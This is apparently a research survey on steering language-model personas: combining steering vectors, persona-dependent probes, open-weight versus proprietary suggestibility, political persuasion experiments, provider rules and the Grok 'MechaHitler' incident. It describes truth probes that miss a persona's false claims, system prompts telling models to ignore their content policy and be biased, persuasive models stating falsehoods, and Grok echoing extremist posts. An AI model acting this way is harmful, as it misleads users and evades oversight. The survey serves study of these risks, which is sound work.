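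Chawla and Dhiman reversed the direction in which they steered a neuron between messages, and the character's mood changed as planned in 18 to 21 of 24 cases. Stronger steering made the replies vaguer instead of colder. When asked for 9 times 6, the aloof character sometimes replied "Who cares about math", which fit the character but didn't answer the question. They compared steering the neuron with steering random neurons and with no steering, but did not test a prompt that simply told the character to be distant, so it is unclear whether the neuron was needed.

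A steering vector might also reduce persona drift. It acts on every token, so a growing conversation cannot dilute it as it may dilute a prompt. DIAL reports an advantage in multi-turn conversations, but it was trained only on single replies.

### When vectors are combined

A believable character has several traits, but *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) states that steering vectors for different traits often interfere when added together. In the two-dimensional example, steering had moved the model to (2, 0.5), where it scored 3.5 on the first trait. Adding a second trait's vector of (−1, 1) moves it to (1, 1.5), where its score on the first trait is 0.5, lower than before any steering.

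Vectors for personality traits can disturb each other in this way because they are rarely at right angles. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding that the directions for the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often measure, depend on each other.

Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward all 171 pairs of their generic traits, with both vectors at full strength. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both fell by more than 20 points from what each had reached alone. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. Combining two steerable traits, such as sarcasm and apathy, is therefore riskier than combining a steerable trait with one the model shows by default, such as conscientiousness if that is a default. Lower steering strengths might have combined the traits better.

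#### Curved geometry

Mixing two personas by averaging them can fail if personas lie along a curve. For example, suppose all personas lie on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, with one at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, where there are no personas. The point halfway between them along the circle is about (0.71, 0.71).

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue that real personas lie on a curved surface of this kind, with roughly 15 to 23 dimensions. They collected activations for about 2,000 personas in three open-weight models and measured the distances between them both in a straight line and along the surface, following paths through neighboring personas. They then used each distance to predict which of two personas behaved more like a third. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and distance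 along the surface 68.2%. This supports curvature, but chance is 50%, so both measures are still often wrong. They also report that steering along the surface gave more coherent blends, mainly where the surface was far from flat.

#### One vector, different personas

A vector found in the default persona may not mean the same thing in another persona. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, measured where 9,493 common words fell on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis inside Llama 3.1 8B. With no persona, the two axes were unrelated (correlation 0.02). When the system prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75). With a conservative Republican persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" instead (0.79). The changes were similar in all eight models they studied.

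The same problem affects attempts to monitor a model. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes to detect truth, using uncontroversial statements and no persona. When the model then played a persona, the probes' ratings of statements on disputed subjects such as election fraud slanted toward that persona's politics. A developer who used such a probe to catch a persona's false claims could miss the ones that the persona treats as true.

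In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a vector in Gemma-3-27B that tracks which of two tasks the model prefers. They derived it from the default assistant, but it also steered the choices of six other personas. In open-ended answers, the vector seemed to amplify whichever persona was active, making an evil character more evil and a contrarian more contrary. It had no measurable effect on how evil the default assistant was.

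Even within one persona, the effect of steering can depend on the question. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that worked on some inputs failed or had the opposite effect on others. A developer who steers the anti-lawn columnist should therefore test the vector with the persona prompt in place, using questions about golf courses and football fields as well as front yards.

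## Are open-weight models easier to bias than proprietary ones?

Open-weight models are easier to bias in one sense, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain or steer the model. Whether they follow a persona more readily is much less clear. They appear at both ends of several rankings, and an update from a single company can change a model's score by more than the average difference between open-weight and proprietary models. Loaded wording seems to sway open-weight models more, but the main study of this compared mostly older open-weight models with newer proprietary ones.

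### Obedience, suggestibility and alterability

"Easier to bias" can refer to three separate properties. Obedience is how well a model takes on an assigned persona. Suggestibility is how far its answers shift when a question's wording, or a detail about the user, merely hints at an opinion. Alterability is how much people with access can change the model itself through fine-tuning or activation steering.

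A model can have one of these properties without the others. The gardening magazine, for example, wants its anti-lawn columnist to be obedient but not suggestible. The columnist should argue against lawns when the system prompt instructs it to, and keep doing so when a reader asks how to "rescue" a "neglected" yard from wildflowers. The 2023 test of Falcon-7B and GPT-4 did not cleanly measure either property, because it used false documents and no persona.

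The comparisons below use villains, stereotypes and positions on contested issues, so they provide evidence about one-sided or objectionable viewpoints but little about opinions that hardly anyone holds.

### Which models follow a persona better?

Yi and colleagues ranked 18 entries (some of them the same model with and without reasoning) by how faithfully they played villains. The top three were GLM-4.6 at 2.96, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning at 2.82, and Kimi K2 at 2.79. All three have published weights, but so does DeepSeek-V3, which came next to last at 2.41. Qwen3-Max, a proprietary model from Alibaba, came last at 2.33.

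The ranking does not separate models by weight status. If the GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi entries count as open-weight and the rest as proprietary, a simple calculation gives these averages:

| | Entries | Average villain score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 7 | 2.69 | 2.41–2.96 |
| Proprietary | 11 | 2.57 | 2.33–2.75 |

The difference is small compared with the changes between versions of the same model. GLM gained 0.41 points between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and DeepSeek gained 0.30 between V3 and V3.1, though both stayed open-weight. Four of the eleven proprietary entries are Claude models, so one company's choices strongly affect the proprietary average. A high score requires both skill at writing characters and willingness to play a villain.

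Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested obedience more directly. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as detaining people without charge after threats to infrastructure. Models responded in free text, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). One system prompt made the model a staunch defender of individual rights, and another a staunch defender of government authority. The steerability score, which can range from 0 to 4, is the difference between a model's highest and lowest average ratings. In practice, these were its averages under the two personas.

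The open-weight model Gemma 3 27B was the most steerable of the eleven models. Its average score was 2.27 without a persona, one of the lowest, but close to 5 when it played the defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least steerable and averaged 2.4 with the same persona.

Claude's strong resistance seems to have been the exception, so it doesn't clearly show that proprietary models in general resist steering. The average steerability in English was 3.10 out of 4, and Claude pulled it down, so the other ten models, three of them proprietary, must have averaged more than 3.10. Claude's resistance also depended on the language. It was less steerable in English than in Romanian or Chinese, the other two languages in the steering test. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training in English may not carry over fully to other languages.

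The political personas used by Bućan and colleagues did not clearly separate open-weight from proprietary models either. Kimi K2 was among the models that moved furthest and DeepSeek moved least, though both are open-weight.

#### An older result that points the other way

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could be more likely than GPT-3.5 to follow harmful instructions. The team asked the March 2023 versions of both models whether they agreed with stereotypes, for example that a certain group is bad at math. One kind of system prompt told the model that it could ignore its content policy, and another also told it to be biased against the group in question. Adding this instruction raised the rate of agreement by 0.535 for GPT-4 and 0.346 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team thought this might be because GPT-4 follows misleading instructions more precisely.

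Both of those models are proprietary, but the team also ran its tests on several open-weight models, including Falcon-7B. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 1, based on the most toxic of several answers to each prompt. The figures are simple averages, calculated here over the study's four sets of user prompts:

| Model | Access | Ordinary system prompt | System prompt meant to provoke toxic text |
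|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Proprietary | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5 | Proprietary | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Falcon-7B | Open-weight | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Open-weight | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Falcon-7B was more toxic than GPT-4 by default, but the hostile prompt changed it far less. Anyone who had measured obedience this way in 2023 would have concluded that GPT-4 was the easier model to bias. Llama-2-7B-Chat has about as many parameters as Falcon-7B and its weights are just as public, yet the prompt had practically no effect on it. (Toxic language is not a viewpoint, of course, and all four models are long out of date.)

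### Which models does wording sway?

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that open-weight models are more suggestible. It tested seven open-weight and three proprietary models on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The open-weight models included Falcon 3 10B, a successor to Falcon-7B.

For each model they used 115 pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms. One version asked whether the UK should give military assistance to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion. The other asked about assistance to the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation. A pair counted as a reversal if the two answers fell on opposite sides of neutral:

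| Answer format | Open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Free text | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Average of the two | 16.9% | 4.2% |

The proprietary average combines very different results. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, close to the open-weight average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. The comparison includes only three proprietary models, so replacing one could change the result a great deal.

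Reversals are also a somewhat unfair measure, because a model that stays neutral cannot reverse. The three judge models that rated the free-text answers often disagreed about which side a proprietary model had taken, or whether it had taken one. Two of the judges put a proprietary model's answer in the same category only 40% to 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for open-weight models. This would happen if the proprietary models hedged more. With Llama 4 Scout as the only judge, the free-text reversal rates rose to 20.5% for open-weight models and 11.3% for proprietary ones. The open-weight rate was then less than twice the proprietary rate, instead of eight times.

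The average size of the shift avoids the problem of the neutral midpoint. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured it for the loaded terms and also for loaded premises, such as the claim that immigration takes jobs from American workers. Averaging their results by weight status gives these shifts on a five-point scale:

| What changed | Answer format | Open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|
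| Terms | Multiple choice | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Terms | Free text | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Premise | Multiple choice | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Premise | Free text | 1.68 | 1.22 |

Open-weight models shifted more in every row, but the difference was slight on multiple-choice premises. Some of that difference may come from a tendency to agree. The open-weight models agreed with both sides' statements on about 20% of the topics, compared with about 9% for the proprietary models.

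The models also adapted to the user's politics. When a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative, the answers of the six open-weight models in this test differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points between the two. The difference was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. This is the only test in which every open-weight model was more suggestible than every proprietary one, though only two proprietary models were left to compare.

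#### The jury that would not budge

A model's resistance to persuasion can be a sign that it is following its instructions. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreates the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve copies of a model played the jurors, each with a personality, manner of speaking and typical arguments taken from the film. Ersoz ran the deliberation nine times with GPT-4o and nine times with the open-weight model Llama-4-Scout.

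Seventeen runs ended without a unanimous verdict. The models differed in how often jurors changed their votes:

| Condition (three runs per model) | GPT-4o, changes per run | Llama-4-Scout, changes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors start with the votes from the film | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Same, plus an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| No starting votes assigned | 0.7 | 3.3 |

Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier RLHF, which he thinks trains a model not to abandon a position it has taken. But many of the jurors' assigned personas call for sticking to a vote. One juror is absolutely certain of the defendant's guilt, another votes out of bigotry, and a timid bank clerk goes along with the majority, which starts at eleven to one for guilty. GPT-4o may have changed fewer votes because it stayed in character better. Ersoz himself mentions that consistency with a persona may add to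 its rigidity.

The evidence doesn't fully support this reading either. According to the house painter's persona, a timing experiment persuades him, so a faithful performance should include some changes of mind. GPT-4o's jurors also hardly changed their votes when they had no assigned vote to defend. Whenever Ersoz assigned starting votes, both models' jurors still held them at the first vote, so the two models were equally obedient at the beginning.

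The instruction to be open-minded makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Llama-4-Scout followed it, while GPT-4o may have ignored it in favor of the persona, so which model was more obedient depends on which instruction should have taken priority. Llama's jurors also sometimes announced a unanimous verdict that the jury hadn't reached and wrote an ending to the scene, so some of their changes of mind may have come from a tendency to finish the story. Vote counts can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would check whether each juror's change of mind fits that juror's persona.

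A model that behaves like GPT-4o in this test might be the better choice for the gardening magazine, because its columnist would be less likely to give in to a persuasive letter from a lawn owner.

### Who can alter the model?

How easily someone can alter a model depends mostly on their access to it. Google can retrain Gemini as freely as anyone can retrain Gemma, but nobody else can retrain Gemini without Google's permission. The maker of an open-weight model also can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

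However, access to a model's weights does not guarantee a large effect. When Graham and colleagues fine-tuned models on one-sided economics answers, the proprietary GPT-4.1 shifted further than the open-weight Gemma 3 12B. The same training data may therefore change a proprietary model more, if its maker allows the fine-tuning. Open-weight models also differ from one another. Activation steering changed fewer traits in gpt-oss-20b than in Qwen3-8B.

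### What else differs between the models

In all these comparisons, the open-weight and proprietary models differed in other ways that could explain the results:

| Comparison | Property | Which models scored higher | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain role-play | Obedience, plus acting skill | Open-weight, slightly | Maker, version, safety training |
| Human rights personas | Obedience | Gemma 3 highest, Claude lowest | Maker, safety training |
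| Toxic system prompts | Obedience | GPT-4 above Falcon-7B, with Llama 2 far below both | Size, safety training |
| Loaded wording | Suggestibility | Open-weight, but GPT-6 Luna close behind | Release date, size, tendency to hedge |
| Jury | Unclear | Llama-4-Scout changed more votes | Maker, post-training |

Model size is the most obvious alternative explanation for the Falcon result, but its effect is less clear in newer work. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that larger models in a family followed political personas better, but Samway and colleagues found Gemma 3 highly steerable at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Size doesn't predict suggestibility well either. On multiple-choice questions with loaded terms, Falcon 3 10B shifted by 0.91 points and Mistral Large, which has about twelve times as many parameters, shifted by 1.01.

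Release dates are a more serious problem for the study of loaded wording. All three of its proprietary models came out in 2026, while five of the seven open-weight models date from 2024 or 2025. If newer models are generally less suggestible, the comparison favors the proprietary ones. The two open-weight models from 2026 don't show whether this is true, because their results differ widely. With multiple-choice answers, loaded terms shifted DeepSeek V4 Flash more than any other model (1.55 points) and Qwen 3.6 27B less than any other open-weight model (0.51).

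Newer models can also be more suggestible. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Loaded terms had about the same effect on both models in multiple choice, but the difference between answers to liberal and conservative users grew from 1.11 points in Gemma 2 to 1.47 in Gemma 3.

The amount and kind of post-training may matter more than whether the weights are public. Llama-2-7B-Chat resists toxic prompts, which shows that a developer can train a small model to refuse and still release its weights. But post-training can make models either better or worse at adopting personas. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF followed assigned stances better than models with only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Yi and colleagues attribute models' poor portrayals of villains to safety training. Calling a model "heavily aligned" does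 not distinguish between these effects. The label is also hard to verify. Ersoz's claim that GPT-4o had more RLHF than Llama-4-Scout rests on public information, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details.

#### Weights and products

Researchers usually access a proprietary model through a product. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) ran five open-weight models on local hardware with no system prompt, and accessed five proprietary models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with its own instructions and filters. The open-weight models complied with harmful requests much more often, but Bugaud notes that the proprietary results reflect the product as a whole. For some requests, Copilot returned nothing even after several attempts, and Bugaud counted these as refusals.

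The persona studies have a milder version of this problem because they also mostly used hosted copies of the open-weight models. Yi and colleagues used APIs or hosted interfaces throughout, and Falcon 3 was the only model Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran themselves. These studies therefore cannot show what a person could do with the raw weights.

Refusals also occur in open-weight models. In the study of loaded wording, Llama 3.1 8B, an older open-weight model, had the highest refusal rate for questions with a user biography, at 29.7% on the first attempt. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9%, and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%.

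### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would compare an open-weight and a proprietary model from the same maker, so that the two share as much as possible of their training data and methods. The study of loaded wording happens to include one such pair from Google:

| What changed | Answer format | Gemma 3 27B (open-weight) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Multiple choice | 1.28 | 0.16 |
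| Terms | Free text | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Premise | Multiple choice | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Premise | Free text | 1.55 | 1.79 |

Gemma was far more suggestible than Gemini in multiple choice, but in free text the difference shrank for loaded terms and reversed for loaded premises. A study using only one format could have found a large difference or almost none, depending on the format. Even this pair is imperfectly matched, because the models were released about a year apart and Google has not published Gemini's size. A better pair would have similar release dates and scores on general ability tests, and ideally the maker would confirm that the sizes were similar.

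The researcher would also run the open-weight model twice, once from the downloaded weights without a system prompt and once through the maker's own service. Suppose a persona moves the downloaded copy by 40 points, the hosted copy by 34 and the proprietary model by 28 (invented numbers). The service accounts for 6 points of the 12-point difference between the downloaded copy and the proprietary model, provided the maker adds the same instructions and filters to both hosted models. Differences between the two models account for the other 6. Both copies need the same settings, including numerical precision, because hosts don't all run models at the same precision. The hosts that Samway and colleagues used ran some models in a compressed 8-bit format and others in a 16-bit one.

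Researchers should test each persona at several strengths, from mild to extreme. Bućan and colleagues found that their strongest left-wing persona sometimes moved a model less than a weaker one did. If the open-weight model follows mild and extreme personas equally well but the proprietary model resists only the extreme ones, the likely cause is a guardrail. If the proprietary model follows personas less closely at every strength, it probably follows instructions less closely in general. Researchers should report both displacement and proximity.

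The researcher could measure suggestibility separately by asking each model pairs of loaded questions, first without a persona and then with one. For example, a reader might ask the anti-lawn columnist about a "wildflower meadow" in one question and an "overgrown lot" in the other. The less the two answers differ, the less the wording affects the persona.

Comparisons between models should include the refusal rate, the result for questions that both models answered, and the range of results possible given the missing answers. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the reported difference between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points, but some answers were still missing after up to five more attempts. Depending on what those answers would have been, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15. Researchers should also check the judge for refusals. Samway and colleagues first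 tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge of other models' answers, and it refused to rate more than half of them.

To separate out the effects of post-training, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest comparing successive checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of its training. Outsiders can do this when a developer publishes the checkpoints, but only the company can do it for a proprietary model.

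Finally, the test needs pairs of models from several developers. Thousands of answers from one pair give a precise result about that pair but little evidence about open-weight models in general. If weight status made no difference, the chance that all $k$ independent pairs would lean the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^k$, or about 6% for five pairs and 3% for six. By the usual 5% standard, a researcher would need at least six developers that publish some of their models and keep others private. Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral all do both, so the researcher would need to find at least two more.

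## When is a deliberately biased persona acceptable, and who is responsible for it?

Whether people know what they are talking to and whether they will take its factual claims at face value matter more than how strong the persona's opinions are. A villain in an openly fictional story can hold any view, but a mildly partisan persona that poses as an ordinary voter deceives everyone who replies to it. Whoever writes the persona and puts it in front of people is mainly responsible for it. The model's maker shares that responsibility as long as it can control how people use the model, and it loses most of that control once the weights are public.

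### How much bias a use needs

A film antagonist needs the most biased persona. A screenwriter creating a demagogue needs the character to show contempt, argue badly and lie, and the audience knows that an actor is speaking lines. The harm stays inside the story unless the dialogue includes practical instructions, such as how to make a weapon, which work just as well when a villain recites them.

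A debate opponent has to argue one side but shouldn't be dishonest, because a student who practices against invented statistics prepares for the wrong arguments. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes a debate partner built on GPT-5.1 that persistently tried to win, and a discussion partner that looked for common ground. After the conversation, the model commented on the merits of the participant's arguments and gave them something to reflect on. Other developers could copy that last step, because it brings the model out of its role before the user leaves.

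A simulated survey respondent should be exactly as biased as the person it represents. Its answers aren't used to persuade the people it talks to, so the danger comes from how researchers use them. A researcher who presents the answers as public opinion misleads readers, and a caricature of a small group misrepresents people who had no say in how they were portrayed.

A party's chatbot only has to express the party's published positions. It may have the mildest opinions of these four personas, but it carries the most risk because it talks to undecided voters, possibly thousands at once, and the party has a strong incentive to leave out whatever hurts its case.

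### The climate skeptic

Suppose a developer writes a climate-skeptic character, a retired engineer who distrusts environmentalists. He might make any of these remarks:

- "A carbon tax would hurt poor families more than it would help the planet."
- "I don't trust people who get paid to worry."
- "The world hasn't warmed since 1998."

The carbon tax remark is a policy judgment, though it rests on checkable facts. The remark about trust expresses an attitude. The remark about warming is false no matter who says it.

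The engineer can make all three remarks in a novel. He can also make them in a classroom exercise if the teacher tells the students beforehand that some of his claims are wrong and goes through them afterward. On an energy company's help page, the claim about warming is misinformation, even if the chatbot has a name and a biography. The anti-Greta that Badyal and colleagues built would be reasonable as a research tool but harmful as a public adviser, even with the same prompt and source book.

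Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes a similar distinction. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so role-play that the user has set up does not count as lying. Who set up the role matters because a user who asks for a skeptic knows to discount the skeptic's claims, but a customer who is unaware of the persona does not.

A developer might therefore allow the engineer his opinions and forbid him false facts. This is difficult because models prompted to persuade tend to get facts wrong even when nobody asks them to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) checked 466,769 claims that models had made while arguing for assigned political positions, and found about 81% accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt told it to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under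 other prompts. The information prompt was also the most persuasive of the eight tested.

False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than with the standard information prompt. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion, and the number of false ones did not improve the prediction. If this holds in general, a developer can insist on accurate facts and lose little of the persona's persuasiveness.

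Checking facts will not catch every kind of slant, however, because advice can be slanted by what it emphasizes even if every sentence in it is true. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared liberal, conservative and neutral versions of a model that advised people on a city budget. The versions used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but they emphasized different aspects of the budget, with the conservative version focusing on security and the liberal one on fairness.

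### Do partisan models change minds?

People who talk with a partisan model tend to move toward its position, at least for a while. Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans, who did not know that an instruction had made their copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo liberal, conservative or neutral. They asked it about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, and also played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

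Democrats who consulted the conservative model moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans, and Republicans who consulted the liberal model moved about as much in the opposite direction. On the obscure topics, five of eight comparisons with the neutral model showed a significant shift toward the biased model's views. In two of the other three, the neutral model had itself moved people to the left, so the liberal model had little further effect.

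About 54% of the people who talked with a biased model noticed the bias. It influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't notice it, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives a better estimate of the effect's size, based on 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 issues. Across the conditions tested, a conversation moved opinions an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than one point.

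Persuading people about candidates seems harder than persuading them about policies, at least in the United States. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) discuss an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favored candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. In Canada and Poland, the shift averaged ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. An honest persona requires disclosure, but these results suggest that disclosure does not remove the persona's influence.

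#### Compared with advertising

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots work better than ordinary campaigning, partly because the models keep changing. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people in which models were about as persuasive as real campaign ads. Including the cost of reaching voters, it estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. It still concludes that chatbots were probably not a substantial threat at the time, because campaigns can show millions of people an ad much more easily than they can get them to chat.

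*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that conversations with newer models raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words in reply to what the person had typed. The team measured opinions immediately afterward.

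*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people altogether, in which models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The share who signed was 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points higher than among people who had chatted about something neutral. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who already had. A party's chatbot might therefore have its most important effect on the party's own supporters, which a study of opinions would miss.

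All these experiments paid their participants, and the researchers doubt that many voters would complete a political conversation with a machine for free. So although the results are strong evidence of how a partisan model can affect people who talk with it, they are weak evidence of its effect on an election.

#### Does the disguise help?

Most of these models argued for a position without claiming to be anyone in particular. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested whether a partisan persona makes a message more persuasive. They had GPT-4 write short messages on vaccine mandates, election fraud and deportations in the voice of a Democrat or a Republican, and showed them to 4,955 Americans.

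Overall, writing in the voice of the reader's own party gave GPT-4 no clear advantage over writing with no persona. Messages with the persona did about 1.2 points better when they argued for a position and about 1.3 points worse when they argued against one, but neither difference was statistically significant. With or without the persona, GPT-4 matched and sometimes beat the hired political consultants. The largest gap was for messages claiming that American elections are rigged, where GPT-4 with the persona did 6.7 points better than the consultants.

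The null result comes with a catch. Readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, so the experiment may have tested a poor disguise. It also used single messages from an unnamed source. The same paper recalls how Russia's Internet Research Agency operated during the 2016 American election, using thousands of fake accounts that posed as liberal voters to discourage other liberals from supporting Hillary Clinton. An operation like that relies on numbers and on apparent membership in a community, and a single message tests neither. (It also shows that propagandists managed to create false personas well before they had capable language models.)

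#### When a partisan persona does good

A biased persona can also correct a user's bias. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans were asked to learn how the other party thinks about environmental policy by spending ten minutes with GPT-4o, which played a typical member of that party. Afterward, their estimates of the other side's views were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their warmth toward that side rose by 4.3 points out of 100. These figures compare the same people before and after, so answering the questions a second time may account for part of the change.

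The benefit also depends on the persona being accurate. The prompt assigned GPT-4o a political party but no positions, so the model supplied the opinions. If it had played a caricature, people could have learned in ten minutes of conversation to dislike their opponents for views those opponents do not hold.

Such a persona seems to be useful because it disagrees. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that agreed with them. The study had only 83 participants in three groups, and the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots was not statistically significant. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes a larger, preregistered experiment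 with subtler personas. GPT-4.1 played either a member of the participant's own party who disagreed with them or a member of the other party who agreed.

### Who can stop a harmful persona

A developer who writes a persona controls its opinions, its audience and what it discloses. The other controls depend on the model:

| | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | The provider's usage policy | The license, plus the policy of any company that hosts the model |
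| Who can detect misuse | The provider, which handles every request | A hosting company, or nobody if the user runs a private copy |
| Who can cut off a user | The provider | A hosting company, but not for private copies |
| Who can withdraw the model | The provider | Nobody, once people have copies |

#### Providers' rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban deceit, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, but have no general ban on opinionated or unpleasant characters. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. A campaign may use the model to help with a speech that a person will deliver. Nobody, inside or outside a campaign, may use it to run a public campaign chatbot, so a party would need a special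 exception to build its chatbot on OpenAI's models.

The gardening magazine's anti-lawn columnist persona seems acceptable under these rules unless a lawn ban goes on the town ballot. A chatbot that tells thousands of readers to replace their lawns with meadows would then be arguing for one side of a ballot measure, and OpenAI counts implied advocacy as well as direct advocacy. The magazine would have to stop the persona from discussing the subject or switch to another model.

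Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters for campaigns. Claude's constitution allows developers to give Claude another name and personality, but even in character, Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

A provider's written rule does not ensure that its model will refuse. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted their assigned side in every conversation. In the second, Claude declined once and discussed both sides instead. For mainstream political opinions, then, proprietary models themselves offer almost no protection, and users must rely on providers to watch for misuse and close accounts.

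#### Licenses

Licenses for open-weight models vary widely in which uses they forbid. Meta's license for its Llama models includes a use policy that forbids disinformation, impersonation without consent and passing off the model's output as human. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a general software license with no rules about deception or politics.

Even a strict license is hard to enforce. Meta can terminate the license of someone who breaks it and sue them, but it first has to identify them, and no one receives a record of how a copy on a private computer is used. Social networks and hosting companies can still remove accounts, whatever model wrote the posts.

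Even a small model can be persuasive enough to cause concern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Llama 3.1 8B moved opinions by about 6 points on its own. The effect rose to about 9 points, on a par with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, when the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and a reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. That reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the system still depended on OpenAI's service. A propagandist would need an open-weight reward model to escape a provider's control completely.

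#### When the provider changes the persona

The rules above rely on the provider to restrain its customers, but the provider can also be the source of the problem, as xAI was in July 2025. On July 8, its chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologized on July 12 and blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions, which had been active for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist views from users' posts in order to be engaging. The company removed the instructions and stressed that the underlying language model was not the cause.

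The lines that xAI quoted described how Grok should reply, but none told it to hold antisemitic opinions. The model produced opinions that matched this manner and the surrounding posts, much as Bućan and colleagues' models produced social views that their personas had not specified. xAI's explanation is plausible, but it does not shift responsibility away from the company. Although users supplied the extremist posts, xAI wrote the instructions, controlled when they took effect and ran the account that published the replies.

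### What the law requires

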